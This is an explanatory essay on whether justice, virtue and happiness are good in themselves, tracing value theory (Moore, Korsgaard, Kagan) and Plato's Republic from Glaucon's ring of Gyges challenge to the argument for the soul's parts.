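# Whether justice, virtue and happiness are good in themselves: Plato's harmony account and its critics

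## What it means to value something for its own sake

Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether justice, virtue and happiness are good in themselves or good only for what they bring. Plato (c. 428–347 BC) took up the question about justice in the *Republic*, a dialogue whose speakers argue over whether a just person is better off than an unjust one even if nobody notices the difference. He argues that justice is a harmony between the parts of a person's soul, and that anyone who has it is better off. Some critics doubt that inner harmony is what people mean by "justice", which ordinarily involves not stealing, cheating or betraying. Others object that his account gives people the wrong reason to be just, or no real reason. Later philosophers, from Aristotle to Kant and Mill, asked the same question about virtue and happiness, and psychologists have since run experiments relevant to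 parts of it.

Some of the disagreement is about words, because philosophers have used "good in itself" in several different senses. An argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

### Where the "why is that good?" questions stop

Suppose someone asks why it is good to help people in need. An obvious answer is that they then have what they need. If asked why that is good, we might say that it pleases them, and we could then be asked why their pleasure is good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), an exchange like this one leads to the claim that the questions must come to an end. Helping gets its goodness from the satisfied need, which gets its goodness from the pleasure. If every item in the chain got its goodness from the next, there would be no goodness for any of them to get. So something in the chain must be good without getting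 its goodness from anything else, and when asked why it is good, we can only answer that it just is. Aristotle makes a similar argument at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

Something has *final value* if it is valuable as an end, for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is valuable as a means to something else.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that derived goodness must come from something that was good to begin with. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley rejected that assumption. He built on the pragmatist John Dewey's idea that the solution to one problem becomes the source of the next, so that an end in one setting is a means in another. Beardsley concluded that nothing is good except through its relation to other things. He added that even if something did have value of its own, nobody could know it, so the idea could play no part in anyone's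 reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the fair reply that something might have such value even if we don't know whether anything does.

That reply doesn't rescue the original argument, because a chain of goods that never ends, or that runs in a circle, is odd but not obviously contradictory. But most people would find particular consequences of Beardsley's view hard to accept, for instance that relief from agony is good only because of what comes after it. Cases like that probably support final value better than the argument about chains does.

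### Ends and means, and where value comes from

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that dividing things into those good in themselves and those good as a means runs two distinctions together. One is between ends and means, and the other is about where a thing's value comes from. *Intrinsic value*, in the strict sense, comes from a thing's own nature. *Extrinsic value* comes from some other source, such as the thing's history, its rarity or somebody's interest in it.

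Treating "extrinsic" and "instrumental" as synonyms misdescribes some of the things people value. Suppose the view from a hilltop is good only because people enjoy it. Its value then comes partly from outside the view, so anyone who equates the two terms must conclude that the view is merely a tool for producing pleasure, like a pill that produces the same feeling. But the walker who climbs the hill wants the view itself. Korsgaard objected to this sort of inference.

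With the two contrasts separated, there are four combinations to consider.

| | Good as an end | Good as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Value from the thing's own nature** | A pleasant experience, as most philosophers see it | No examples |
| **Value from another source** | A rare stamp; a pen with a famous history | Penicillin; a bus ticket |

Nothing is useful by its own nature alone, because usefulness depends on effects, which lie outside the thing. This is why one box has no examples. The same object can have several kinds of value at once. Health, for example, is pleasant to have and also lets people work. Glaucon, a speaker in the *Republic*, puts such goods in a separate class.

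The disputed combination is something valued as an end whose value comes from outside it. Beardsley's example was a rare stamp, which a collector may want for its own sake even though its value depends on how many others like it exist. Kagan (1998) argued in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that a thing's value as an end may depend partly on its relations to other things, and even on its usefulness. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Nobody would put a physically identical pen from the same workshop in a museum. Korsgaard's example was a mink coat. Without cold weather nobody would have thought of coats, but people who long for a mink would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer.

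Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepted the two contrasts but found a gap in them. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, so he doesn't value it for its own sake. He doesn't value it as a means either, since he isn't after any effect that the ring produces. Valuing something for the sake of something else therefore includes more than valuing it as a means. The same distinction applies to justice, since a person could care about keeping promises for the sake of a friendship without treating the promises as a way to keep the friend.

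Some things are good only under certain conditions. Money may be good only if its owner uses it wisely, and Kant held that happiness is good only when it comes with a good will. Philosophers call this *conditional value*. It is easy to mistake for instrumental value, but something that is good only under a condition may still be worth wanting for its own sake when that condition is met.

Philosophers use different terms for this kind of value. Kagan writes "intrinsic value" where Korsgaard writes "final value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the older term "intrinsic" but acknowledges that "final" is more suitable. The sentence "justice has intrinsic value" can therefore mean either that justice is worth wanting for its own sake or that its worth depends on nothing outside it, and someone could accept the first claim but deny the second.

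### Grounded value and derivative value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even when something is good for its own sake, there is normally an explanation of why it is good. A pleasant experience, for example, is good because it is pleasant. Philosophers say that its value is *grounded* in its pleasantness. This value is not *derivative*, because pleasantness is a feature of the experience, not a second good from which the experience gets its value. Value is derivative when a thing has it because something else is good, as a dentist's appointment is good because healthy teeth are.

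A philosopher who thinks justice is good in itself can still explain what makes it good. They can point to features of justice, such as the order it involves, without treating it as a means. An explanation that appeals to some further good is of a different kind, and it can be hard to tell which kind Plato is giving.

The word "source" is ambiguous in a related way. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, explain the ambiguity with chess. Whether a move is legal depends on the move and the position of the pieces, but only because people have agreed on the rules. Value could work the same way. Perhaps nothing would be good if nobody wanted anything, but people want a piece of music for its own features. Its value would then depend on those features, even though they give it value only because people want them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen conclude that Korsgaard's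 appeal to human interests does not by itself show that there are ends with extrinsic value. They think objects such as the pen make a better case, and they add other examples, including a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that these examples fail as well. His argument against the pen has three steps:

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because the pen was useful in bringing about something good. Kagan says as much himself.
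2. The pen was useful in that sense only because the thing it helped to bring about, the end of slavery, was good.
3. So the pen's value depends on the value of something else, which makes it derivative, and derivative value is not final value.

The same is true of Diana's dress, since its value would be different if she had been a villain. Tucker thinks that people value such things sentimentally. He also considers the objection that value is derivative only if it comes *entirely* from another good. He answers that this definition would make far too many kinds of value non-derivative. Even a knife's usefulness would qualify, because it depends partly on the shape of the blade.

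This argument is strong against the example of the pen and probably against that of the dress, but it is weaker against the stamp. Rarity is a relation between the stamp and other stamps, not a further good from which the stamp's value could derive. The same goes for a wilderness that is precious because no human being has ever touched it. One can doubt whether rarity makes anything good at all. If it does, some ends have extrinsic value, and justice might be one of them. Its worth might depend on circumstances, such as the presence of other people, without being instrumental.

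### Parts and causes

An orchestra rehearses a symphony in the afternoon and performs it in the evening. The rehearsal is a *cause* of the performance, while the slow movement is a *constituent*, a part of the good thing itself. If the players were good enough, they could skip the rehearsal and the audience would miss nothing, but they could not leave out the slow movement and still play the whole symphony.

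In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore compared the relation of part to whole with the relation of means to end. In both cases, one can say that something is good because of what it contributes to. The important difference is that a means, unlike a part, can disappear once the end is achieved. Moore criticized John Stuart Mill for ignoring this difference when he said that things people first want as means to happiness become parts of it, a claim Moore called absurd. The criticism may be unfair, since a thing might be a means at one time and a part later.

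Moore held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. A part can matter a great deal to a good whole while having almost no value by itself. For example, a single chord from a slow movement may be worth very little on its own, but the movement would be worse without it.

"Justice makes for a happy life" is ambiguous in this way. It could mean that just people tend to be happy, as people who rehearse tend to play well. It could also mean that a happy life consists partly in being just. Someone who wants to be just for the second reason isn't using justice to get something else, or at least not in the way a musician uses a rehearsal.

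Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count a thing's relations to its own parts, such as a car's having four seats, among its internal features. If the soul has parts, and harmony consists in how those parts relate to one another, then the value of harmony would come from the soul's own nature and not from anything outside it. Plato's account therefore at least has the right form for a claim about intrinsic value.

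### Moore's isolation test

Moore tested whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone, with no effects or surroundings, and asking whether its existence would still be good. Money fails this test because there would be nothing to buy. Moore also used similar thought experiments against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compared a world containing only pleasure with one that has slightly less pleasure but also has knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. A hedonist has to call the first world better, which Moore found absurd.

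The test usefully strips away a thing's consequences, but it also strips away every other relation. A rare stamp alone in an empty universe seems to lose its value, because a stamp is rare only among other stamps. Beardsley made nearly the same point when he said that the Post Office could destroy the stamp's value without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. He concluded that the stamp is not valuable for its own sake. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen noticed that this follows only if value for its own sake must rest on the thing's own nature, which is the point in dispute. The example does establish that the stamp's value isn't intrinsic in the strict sense, but nobody had claimed that it was.

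Ordinary justice is awkward to test in this way because it involves treating other people fairly. One would have to isolate a whole situation with at least two people in it, rather than a single person's conduct.

### Good, and good for someone

Suppose that John is a villain in excellent health. His health is good for John, but many people would deny that it is good, and some would say that it is bad, given what he does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate what is good from what is good *for* a particular person, meaning in that person's interest. For both kinds of good, we can ask whether something is good as an end or only as a means. John's health, for example, may be good for him as an end, and not just because it helps him to rob people.

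Philosophers disagree about which of the two ideas explains the other. Moore thought that only plain goodness made sense. He argued that someone who calls a thing "my own good" must mean either that it is good absolutely or that it is not good at all. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that everything good is good for some person or animal, and that this is why it is good. But she does not think that everything good for someone is good. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to earn a living as an assassin, but nobody has a reason to help him acquire them.

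The main question of the *Republic* is what is good for the just person. Showing that just people make the world better would not answer it, because they might be worse off themselves while everyone else benefits. Showing that justice benefits the just person would also not settle whether justice is good in any wider sense.

People can also value something that isn't valuable, or value something in the wrong way. Langton gives the example of a miser who loves money for its own sake, though it is good only for what it buys. A schemer treats another person as a mere means, though people have value in themselves, and a child loves a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. Something can also be valuable without anyone realizing it, as penicillin was for thousands of years. A survey showing that most people value honesty for its own sake would therefore not settle whether they are right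 to.

### The Greek words, and the *Republic*

Plato's terms do not match the English ones exactly. *Dikaiosune*, usually translated as "justice", covers fair dealing, paying debts, keeping agreements and respecting what belongs to others. It is a quality of people at least as much as of laws or courts, and some translators have preferred "morality" or "righteousness". Aristotle later distinguished a broad sense of the word, meaning all good conduct towards other people, from a narrower one about fair shares.

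The Greek word translated as "virtue" is *arete*, and "excellence" is often a closer translation. Greek speakers used it for whatever makes a thing good of its kind, and applied it to horses and knives as well as to people. English keeps a trace of this use, as when Korsgaard writes of the virtues of a hammer, which must be heavy enough to drive a nail and light enough for a person to control. The British philosopher Peter Geach went further and argued that "good" always works like this. A good singer is good *as a singer*, and it doesn't follow that she is a good person. So when Plato asks about the *arete* of a human being, he assumes that someone can be good as a human being, in something like the way that a sharp knife is good as a knife, and many modern readers resist that assumption.

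The most misleading of the translations is "happiness", the usual one for *eudaimonia*. In Greek ethics, *eudaimonia* means a life that goes well for the person living it. Aristotle reports that people generally equate it with living well and doing well, and he denies that a single day can make anyone happy. A person can be cheerful but lack *eudaimonia*, or mistakenly think they have it. In this sense, the claim that just people are happier means that their lives go better for them.

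Plato wrote the *Republic* around 375 BC, and later editors divided it into ten books. Socrates narrates the whole work, a conversation set in a house in Piraeus, the port of Athens. The real Socrates was Plato's teacher. He left no writings, and an Athenian jury condemned him to death in 399 BC. In Book 1 he discusses justice with his elderly host Cephalus, Cephalus's son Polemarchus, and Thrasymachus, a visiting teacher of rhetoric who thinks that people lose out by being just. From Book 2 onwards his main partners are Plato's brothers, Glaucon and Adeimantus. Plato never speaks. Most readers take Socrates' conclusions to be Plato's own, which is a reasonable guess, though nothing in the dialogue confirms it. Scholars cite passages by the page numbers of a 1578 edition, so Book 2, where Glaucon reopens the argument, begins at 357a.

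## Glaucon's challenge and the ring of Gyges

In Book 1 of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that justice is simply the advantage of the stronger. He argues that the rulers of a city, whether a tyrant or the people, make laws to suit themselves, call obedience to those laws just and punish anyone who disobeys. Socrates objects that a true ruler looks after his subjects as a doctor looks after patients. Thrasymachus replies that shepherds look after sheep too, but fatten them for their masters' benefit and their own.

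Thrasymachus goes on to argue that being just benefits someone else. The just man ends up with less when a business partnership breaks up, and he pays more tax on the same property. If he holds public office, he neglects his own affairs and annoys his friends by refusing to do them unjust favours. The unjust man does better on every count, as long as he works on a large enough scale. Cities punish burglars and kidnappers, but when a tyrant seizes everyone's property and enslaves the citizens, people call him happy. Thrasymachus therefore counts injustice as good judgement and justice as noble simplicity.

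These claims are hard to reconcile. A tyrant who pursues his own interests does what benefits the stronger party, so he should count as just, yet Thrasymachus treats him as the perfect example of injustice. Pomona College's *Glaucon's Challenge* (2024), a set of course notes in political philosophy, calls Thrasymachus "a bit of a mess" and suggests that Plato probably made him so on purpose. The claim that matters for the rest of the dialogue is that anyone who can get away with injustice is better off being unjust.

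Socrates gets Thrasymachus to give in, but his arguments are not very convincing. One is that even a gang of thieves would achieve nothing if its members kept wronging one another. That may be true, but it makes justice look like a useful tool for thieves. Socrates adds that injustice would divide a single person against himself in the same way, but at this point he has given little reason to believe it. By the end Thrasymachus agrees only to please him, and Socrates admits that he has been arguing about whether justice benefits the just person without first finding out what justice is.

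Glaucon is not satisfied either. At the start of Book 2 he complains that Thrasymachus gave up too soon, like a snake that Socrates had charmed. Glaucon believes just people are better off, but he has never heard anyone prove it. So he offers to make the best case he can for injustice and asks Socrates to answer it.

### Three kinds of goods

Before making that case, Glaucon sorts goods into three kinds (357b–358a). People welcome the first kind only for its own sake. Glaucon's examples are joy and harmless pleasures that lead to nothing beyond the enjoyment. People love the second kind, which includes understanding, sight and health, both for its own sake and for its results. The third kind is laborious or painful, and people put up with it only for the rewards. It includes exercise, medical treatment, the practice of medicine and other ways of making money.

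Socrates classes justice with sight and health, which he considers the finest kind of good. He says that anyone who is going to be happy must love it both because of itself and because of what comes from it. Scholars dispute what "because of itself" covers, particularly whether it includes some of justice's effects on the soul. Glaucon replies that most people class justice with exercise and medicine, as a burden that people take on for rewards and a good reputation.

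The third kind is narrower than "instrumentally valuable", since its members are unpleasant as well as useful. A bus ticket is useful and no trouble to own, so it has no obvious place in the scheme. Where something belongs may also vary from person to person. McAleer's example in *A Fresh Start* is running, which some people enjoy and others do only for their health. *Plato on Goods, from Socrates to Glaucon and back* bases its interpretation on a related point, that Glaucon sorts goods by whether people find them desirable, while Socrates counts a thing as good for people if it makes them live better. If so, the two men could agree that most people find justice a chore and still disagree about whether it does them good.

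### Justice as a compromise

Glaucon's case for injustice has three parts. He describes how justice began, then argues that people practise it unwillingly, and that they are right to be unwilling because the unjust life is better. He attributes all of this to other people and says he doesn't believe it himself.

According to the first part, doing wrong is naturally good for the wrongdoer and suffering wrong is bad, but the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. Suppose each wrong benefits the wrongdoer by 2 and harms the victim by 5. People who commit one wrong and suffer one end up at minus 3, so they would do better to agree on a truce, which leaves everyone at 0. They make laws and call whatever the laws command "just". Justice is therefore a compromise between the best situation, doing wrong with impunity, and the worst, suffering wrong without being able to take revenge.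 Glaucon says that someone strong enough to wrong others safely would be mad to agree to the truce. In this example, that person would get 2 without it and 0 with it.

Glaucon's account sounds more respectable than Thrasymachus's. According to Pomona College, Thrasymachus portrays justice as a fraud, whereas Glaucon describes a reasonable-looking deal. The speakers nevertheless treat the two views as the same, probably because both imply that a sufficiently powerful person has no reason to be just.

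Later philosophers who thought of justice as an agreement faced the same difficulty. Morris and Singpurwalla (2013), in *Ring of Gyges*, point to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's character the Foole, who asks whether injustice might sometimes be the reasonable way to look after oneself. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had to answer a "sensible knave", who accepts that honesty is a good general rule and plans to profit from the exceptions. Hume also imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never make people feel their resentment. He thought that people would be bound by humanity, but not by justice, to treat them gently. Someone with enough power over everyone else would likewise have no duties of justice to them.

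Even if Glaucon is right about how justice began, it doesn't follow that people value it only as protection. People may have started cooking to make food safer to eat, but many now value cooking for its own sake. Glaucon therefore needs evidence about what people want from justice now, and his story about a ring is meant to provide it.

### The ring

In the story, a shepherd worked for the king of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey. After a storm and an earthquake, the ground opened where he was grazing his flock. He climbed down and found a hollow bronze horse, and inside it a larger than human corpse wearing nothing but a gold ring, which he took. Later, at the shepherds' monthly meeting, he happened to turn the ring's setting towards the inside of his hand, and the others began to talk as if he had left. He tested the ring until he was sure it made him invisible. Then he got himself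 chosen as one of the messengers to the king, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne.

Philosophers call this the ring of Gyges, although in the text it belongs to an ancestor of Gyges. In a note to his 1930 translation of the *Republic*, Paul Shorey adds that the Greek historian Herodotus told a similar story about Gyges himself, without a ring.

Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He claims that nobody would be strong-willed enough to leave other people's property alone when he could take what he liked from the market, enter any house, sleep with anyone and kill or free whomever he chose. Both men, he says, would behave the same way, which he takes as strong evidence that people are just only under compulsion.

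Glaucon also claims that if someone had the ring and refused to use it for any wrong, everyone who knew would think him a pitiable fool. They would praise him in front of one another, but only because each of them is afraid of becoming a victim. This claim matters more than the prediction about behaviour. Many people give in to temptation and do things they believe to be wrong, which doesn't show that they care nothing for what is right. Thinking it stupid to refuse is stronger evidence that they don't care.

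The story is about one shepherd, so it can't establish either claim about everybody. McAleer suggests that such questions about human nature may be better left to fields like psychology. Researchers have since run experiments on whether people are honest when nobody can observe them. For Socrates' purposes, the ring is mainly a vivid illustration of a common opinion that he must show to be mistaken.

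### Two lives

Glaucon compares the life of a perfectly just man with that of a perfectly unjust one (360e–362c). The perfectly unjust man is like a first-rate ship's pilot or doctor. He knows what he can and can't bring off, and if he slips, he can recover by persuasion or force. An unjust man who gets caught is a bungler, so the perfect one has a spotless reputation. McAleer's modern example is Bernard Madoff, the American financier who cheated investors out of billions of dollars. They would not have given him their money if they had thought he was a crook.

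The perfectly just man wants to be good and not merely to seem good. Glaucon takes away his reputation for justice, because a man with that reputation receives honours and gifts, and nobody could tell whether he was just for its own sake or for the rewards. Glaucon then gives him a reputation for the worst injustice, which lasts until he dies. People will whip him, rack him, chain him, burn out his eyes and finally crucify him. Meanwhile the unjust man governs the city, marries into whatever family he likes, wins his lawsuits, helps his friends, harms his enemies and offers the gods magnificent sacrifices. Glaucon asks which of the two is happier.

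Glaucon gives two different descriptions of an unjust person. As Pomona College points out, when Glaucon introduces the ring he speaks of a natural desire to outdo others and keep getting more (359c), but the successful man he describes later is simply willing to break the rules to get what he wants (362b–c). What that man wants might be quite modest. An argument that endless greed makes people miserable would count against a man who can never have enough, but not against one who cheats on a single contract and retires to the country. The second man's life is also the more attractive one.

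### What Adeimantus adds

Socrates is about to reply when Glaucon's brother Adeimantus says that the most important point is still missing. Glaucon has reported what people say in favour of injustice, but Adeimantus is more troubled by what they say in favour of justice. Fathers tell their sons to be just because a good name brings office and a good marriage. Homer and Hesiod promise the just heavy crops, woolly sheep and oak trees full of acorns and bees. Others promise them an endless drinking party in the afterlife, while the unjust lie in mud or carry water in a sieve. Adeimantus says nobody has ever praised justice except for the reputation, honours and gifts it brings.

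A clever young man who hears all this can conclude that he should be unjust but seem just, since the rewards go to those who seem just. Concealment is difficult, but so is everything worth having, and he can join political clubs and hire teachers of persuasion. The gods might still see him, but he has nothing to fear from them if they don't exist or take no interest in human affairs. If they do take an interest, people know this only from the poets. The same poets say that sacrifices and prayers can win the gods over, so he can do wrong and pay for the sacrifices out of the profits.

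Irani, in *The Significance of Politics*, thinks that scholars have underrated Adeimantus's speech by treating it as a repetition of Glaucon's. On his reading, Glaucon finds the motive for injustice in human nature, while Adeimantus finds it in what people hear from parents, priests and poets. The distinction seems right, and it points to a problem with teaching children to be honest only because honesty is rewarded. This gives them a reason to look honest, but no reason to be honest when they can look honest anyway.

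Adeimantus therefore asks Socrates to leave out reputation with gods as well as with humans (366e, 367b–e). Socrates must explain what justice and injustice each do to the person who has them, whether or not anyone notices. Without this condition, he could have said that the gods will compensate the man on the rack. Socrates accepts the condition and asks for the rewards back only in Book 10, when he believes he has made his case. *What are the Wages of Justice?* observes that all the rewards he then describes, in this life and the next, depend on gods or other people recognizing that the person is just.

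### Good because of itself, but not always better

The brothers want to hear both that justice is good because of itself and that it is better than injustice "without exception", in Glaucon's words (357b). These claims are easy to confuse, but the second is much stronger. To illustrate, suppose that being just adds 3 to how well a person's life goes and that seeming just adds 10.

| | Seems just | Seems unjust |
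|---|---|---|
| **Is just** | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| **Is unjust** | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In each column, the just person is 3 better off than the unjust person with the same reputation. Justice is therefore worth something apart from reputation, and a person with these values could sensibly want it for its own sake. But Glaucon compares the just man who seems unjust, who has 3, with the unjust man who seems just, who has 10. The unjust man is much better off in this comparison, even though justice is good because of itself.

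To test only whether justice is good in itself, Glaucon could have given the just man and the unjust man the same reputation and looked for any difference between them. He gives them opposite reputations instead, which makes the test harder. Passing it would be impressive, but if justice failed, it could still be good in itself, like sight and health, which people sometimes sensibly risk for other things.

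These numbers also favor the just man because they subtract nothing for his bad reputation. If torture and disgrace took away 20, he would end up at minus 17, and justice would have to be worth more than 30 for him to overtake the unjust man's 10. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* notes that the brothers should be satisfied if the just are always closer to happiness than the unjust, even in circumstances where no just person could be happy.

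Adeimantus also asks for proof that justice is the greatest good a soul can contain. Even that proof might not show that justice outweighs other goods combined. If justice were worth 8, and wealth and honour 5 each, justice would be the greatest single good but worth less than the other two together.

These sums assume that the values add, so that a good reputation is worth 10 to anybody who has it. That may be false. Some philosophers have thought that wealth and honour benefit only people virtuous enough to use them well. If they were right, the unjust man would get nothing from his 10, and the just man would be better off with his 3. Socrates can therefore meet the brothers' demand by arguing either that justice is worth more than everything on the other side, or that those other things are not worth much to an unjust person.

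### Does approving of Gyges rule out valuing justice?

The same arithmetic raises a problem for the story of the ring. A person with the ring can steal unseen, so he gets the 10 for reputation whether or not he is just. If he values the loot that tempts him at 5 and justice for its own sake at 3, using the ring brings him to 15 and being just brings him to 13. He therefore uses the ring, even though he values justice for its own sake as much as before.

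Two scholars of ancient philosophy, Terence Irwin and Christopher Shields, have made this objection. Irwin wrote in 1999 that Gyges might value justice slightly for its own sake but think the good consequences of injustice outweigh that value. Shields wrote in 2006 that the choice may be a matter of degree. If they are right, Glaucon's story can show that people don't value justice above everything, but not that they value it only for its results. Irwin concludes that Glaucon aims only to show that people don't think justice is better in every possible circumstance.

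Paytas and Baima (2019), in *Intrinsic valuing and the limits of justice*, reject both the objection and Irwin's account of Glaucon's aim. They point out that just before the story, Glaucon says most people consider justice a burden, and that he introduces the ring to show that people are just unwillingly. He seems to be arguing that nobody values justice for its own sake at all.

Their main reply depends on the idea that a moral ideal excludes some reasons for acting but not others. They describe a hiring manager who says that she values racial equality for its own sake, but who always favours applicants of her own race because she thinks it right to help them. Either she doesn't know what racial equality is or she doesn't value it. A second manager discriminates because her boss would otherwise fire her, and she would lose the health insurance that pays for her sick daughter's care. She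 may sincerely value racial equality but value her daughter's life more. The cases differ because racial equality excludes favouritism towards one's own race as a reason for hiring someone, but doesn't exclude concern for a sick child.

Justice, they argue, excludes certain reasons too. A just person must regard other people's interests as limiting what he may do in pursuit of wealth and power. Anyone who approves of Gyges thinks that a large enough gain in wealth and power justifies ignoring those interests completely. So the very considerations that justice is supposed to restrain have outweighed it. From this Paytas and Baima reconstruct Glaucon's argument:

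1. Anyone who pursues justice as a part of their own good, and not as a means, is trying to become a just person.
2. Anyone who is trying to become a just person has a reasonably stable commitment to justice, which doesn't depend on how much they could gain by ignoring other people's interests.
3. So anyone who pursues justice as a part of their own good has such a commitment. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Anyone who would approve, on reflection, of what Gyges did lacks such a commitment, because they reject norms that are central to justice.
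5. Everyone would approve of it, at least in private.
6. So nobody has a stable commitment to justice. (From 4 and 5.)
7. So nobody pursues justice as a part of their own good. (From 3 and 6.)

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must lie in steps 1, 2, 4 or 5.

Step 4 looks secure. Gyges commits murder and treason to get a throne, and it is hard to see how someone could calmly approve of that and still be committed to treating people fairly. The step also allows for weakness, since Paytas and Baima accept that a person who values justice might give in to temptation, as long as she would not defend what she did.

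Steps 1 and 2 are more doubtful. Imagine a referee who has turned down many small bribes that nobody would ever have discovered, but who thinks it would be reasonable to take ten million. He has given up money for fairness and got nothing in return, which is good evidence that he cares about fairness for its own sake to some extent. He isn't committed to fair refereeing in the way that Paytas and Baima require, since a fair referee wouldn't take a bribe of any size. They would say that he values some fair results but hasn't adopted fairness as an ideal, and that he can't get the benefit of being just by acting justly only when he gives up little by doing so. But that leaves a third possibility between adopting an ideal and treating it as a mere means, which is all that Irwin and Shields need.

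The dispute therefore depends on what it means to value justice for its own sake. If it means trying to be a just person, Paytas and Baima are right that no one can do it while approving of Gyges. Irwin and Shields are right if it means giving justice some weight apart from its results. Glaucon needs the second meaning, because he says that most people see justice as they see medical treatment, as something they would avoid altogether if it brought no reward. The referee doesn't see fairness that way. So even on Paytas and Baima's interpretation, the ring would show that nobody is devoted to justice, which is a serious charge, but not that justice belongs with medicine and exercise.

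Step 5 is the weakest, and Paytas and Baima don't try to establish it. They argue only that if Glaucon is right about what everyone would endorse, then nobody values justice for its own sake. Many readers will deny that they would approve of the murder, and Glaucon's reply, that they would deny it only in public, is hard to check. Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would show only what people value, and they might all be mistaken. Paytas and Baima accept this, but say that such a widespread mistake would need a good explanation.

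### Where a reply could begin

Morris and Singpurwalla identify three claims in Glaucon's case that a defender of justice could deny: that justice is an agreement, that happiness consists largely of possessions and power, and that people have reason to do only what makes them happy. Kantian philosophers deny the third. They hold that people owe one another just treatment whether or not they benefit from giving it, but they then have to explain where the reason to give it comes from.

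The philosopher David Gauthier kept the idea of an agreement but disputed the account of happiness. He argued that people need companionship and shared projects, which even the owner of the ring could not get by theft. This is plausible, but it gives the owner a reason to be just only to the people whose company he wants, so he could still rob strangers.

Plato denies both of the first two claims. Socrates will argue that justice is a condition of a person's soul, not a bargain with other people, and that no amount of money or power could make life worth living without it.

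## Justice as harmony in the soul

Socrates begins his reply to Glaucon and Adeimantus by talking about cities. He says that a city, like a person, can be just, and that justice should be easier to see in a city because it is bigger (368c–369a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reason unconvincing, but notes that Book 1 had already ruled out more direct approaches. Socrates could not simply list the actions that justice requires, because such lists have exceptions. When Cephalus suggested that justice means telling the truth and returning what one owes, Socrates asked about a friend who lends someone weapons, goes mad and wants them back. Socrates also could not define justice as whatever makes a person happy, since that would assume what he was trying to show.

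Socrates can start with the city because the brothers readily grant that a just city does better than an unjust one. If he can explain why, he has a model to try out on a person. The analogy only has to supply that model. A definition of justice that came to him in a dream would serve equally well if it turned out to fit people.

At times Socrates claims more for the analogy. He argues that if we call both a city and a man just, they must be alike in what makes them just (435a–b). But we can use the same word for two things without their sharing a quality. We call both people and climates healthy, and by a healthy climate we mean only one that keeps people well. Socrates also argues that a city gets its qualities from its citizens, as the Thracians' fierceness makes Thrace fierce (435e). This is plausible for fierceness, but if it held for justice, a city would be just because its citizens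 were, whereas Socrates explains a city's justice by how its classes divide the work. He is more cautious at 434d–435a, where he says that if the definition doesn't fit a person, he and Glaucon will go back to the city and try again, rubbing the two together like fire-sticks until they get a spark.

### Four virtues in a city

The imaginary city has three classes. Farmers, craftsmen and traders produce what everyone needs, soldiers called auxiliaries defend the city, and a small group of rulers governs it. Socrates assumes that this city, if properly founded, is completely good and therefore wise, brave, moderate and just. He looks for the first three virtues and takes whatever is left to be justice.

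The city is wise because its rulers know how to manage the whole of it, and brave because its soldiers hold on to what they have learned about which things are worth fearing. Plato compares their education to dyeing. Dyers prepare white wool so carefully that no washing takes the purple out, and a good education should fix the soldiers' beliefs so firmly that pleasure, pain, fear and desire can't wash them away. Moderation belongs to all the classes, since it is their agreement about who should rule. Justice, the remaining virtue, is the principle on which Socrates founded the city, that each person should do the work that suits their nature and not meddle in anyone else's. A carpenter and a cobbler could swap tools without doing much harm, but a rich trader who forced his way into the army, or a soldier who forced his way into the government, would ruin the city.

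This search by elimination is a weak argument, because it works only if those four virtues are the whole of goodness. Plato's translator Paul Shorey says in his notes that Plato knew it proved nothing and was only setting out what he assumed for other reasons. Shorey also concedes that Socrates partly begs the question against Thrasymachus, who denied that justice was good to have. The definition therefore has to be justified by how well it works when Socrates applies it to a person.

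### Why the soul must have parts

The definition applies only if a person contains something like the three classes. Socrates argues for this from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing and at the same time (436b). A man who stands still while waving his arms is no exception, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. A spinning top is no exception either, because its axis stays in place while its rim goes round.

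Socrates then considers people who are thirsty but refuse to drink (439a–d). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as a modern example, someone who is about to have surgery. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing can both pursue a thing and reject it at the same time with the same part of itself.
2. To want a drink is to pursue it, and to refuse a drink is to reject it.
3. Some people want a drink and refuse it at the same time.
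4. So the part of them that wants the drink is different from the part that refuses it.

The patient refuses to drink because she has worked out that it would be dangerous, so Socrates calls the part of her soul that refuses *reason*. He calls the part that thirsts *appetite*.

Before reaching this conclusion, Socrates insists that thirst is simply a desire for drink, not for *good* drink (437d–439a). His argument needs this distinction. If thirst were a desire for a drink that was good for her, the patient would stop being thirsty as soon as the surgeon explained the risk, and her thirst and her judgement could never conflict.

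Hobbes explained mental conflict more simply. He thought that people in this state alternate quickly between wanting a thing and rejecting it, which an undivided mind could do. This is probably right for some kinds of indecision. It fits the patient less well, because she doesn't seem to stop being thirsty whenever she remembers why she mustn't drink.

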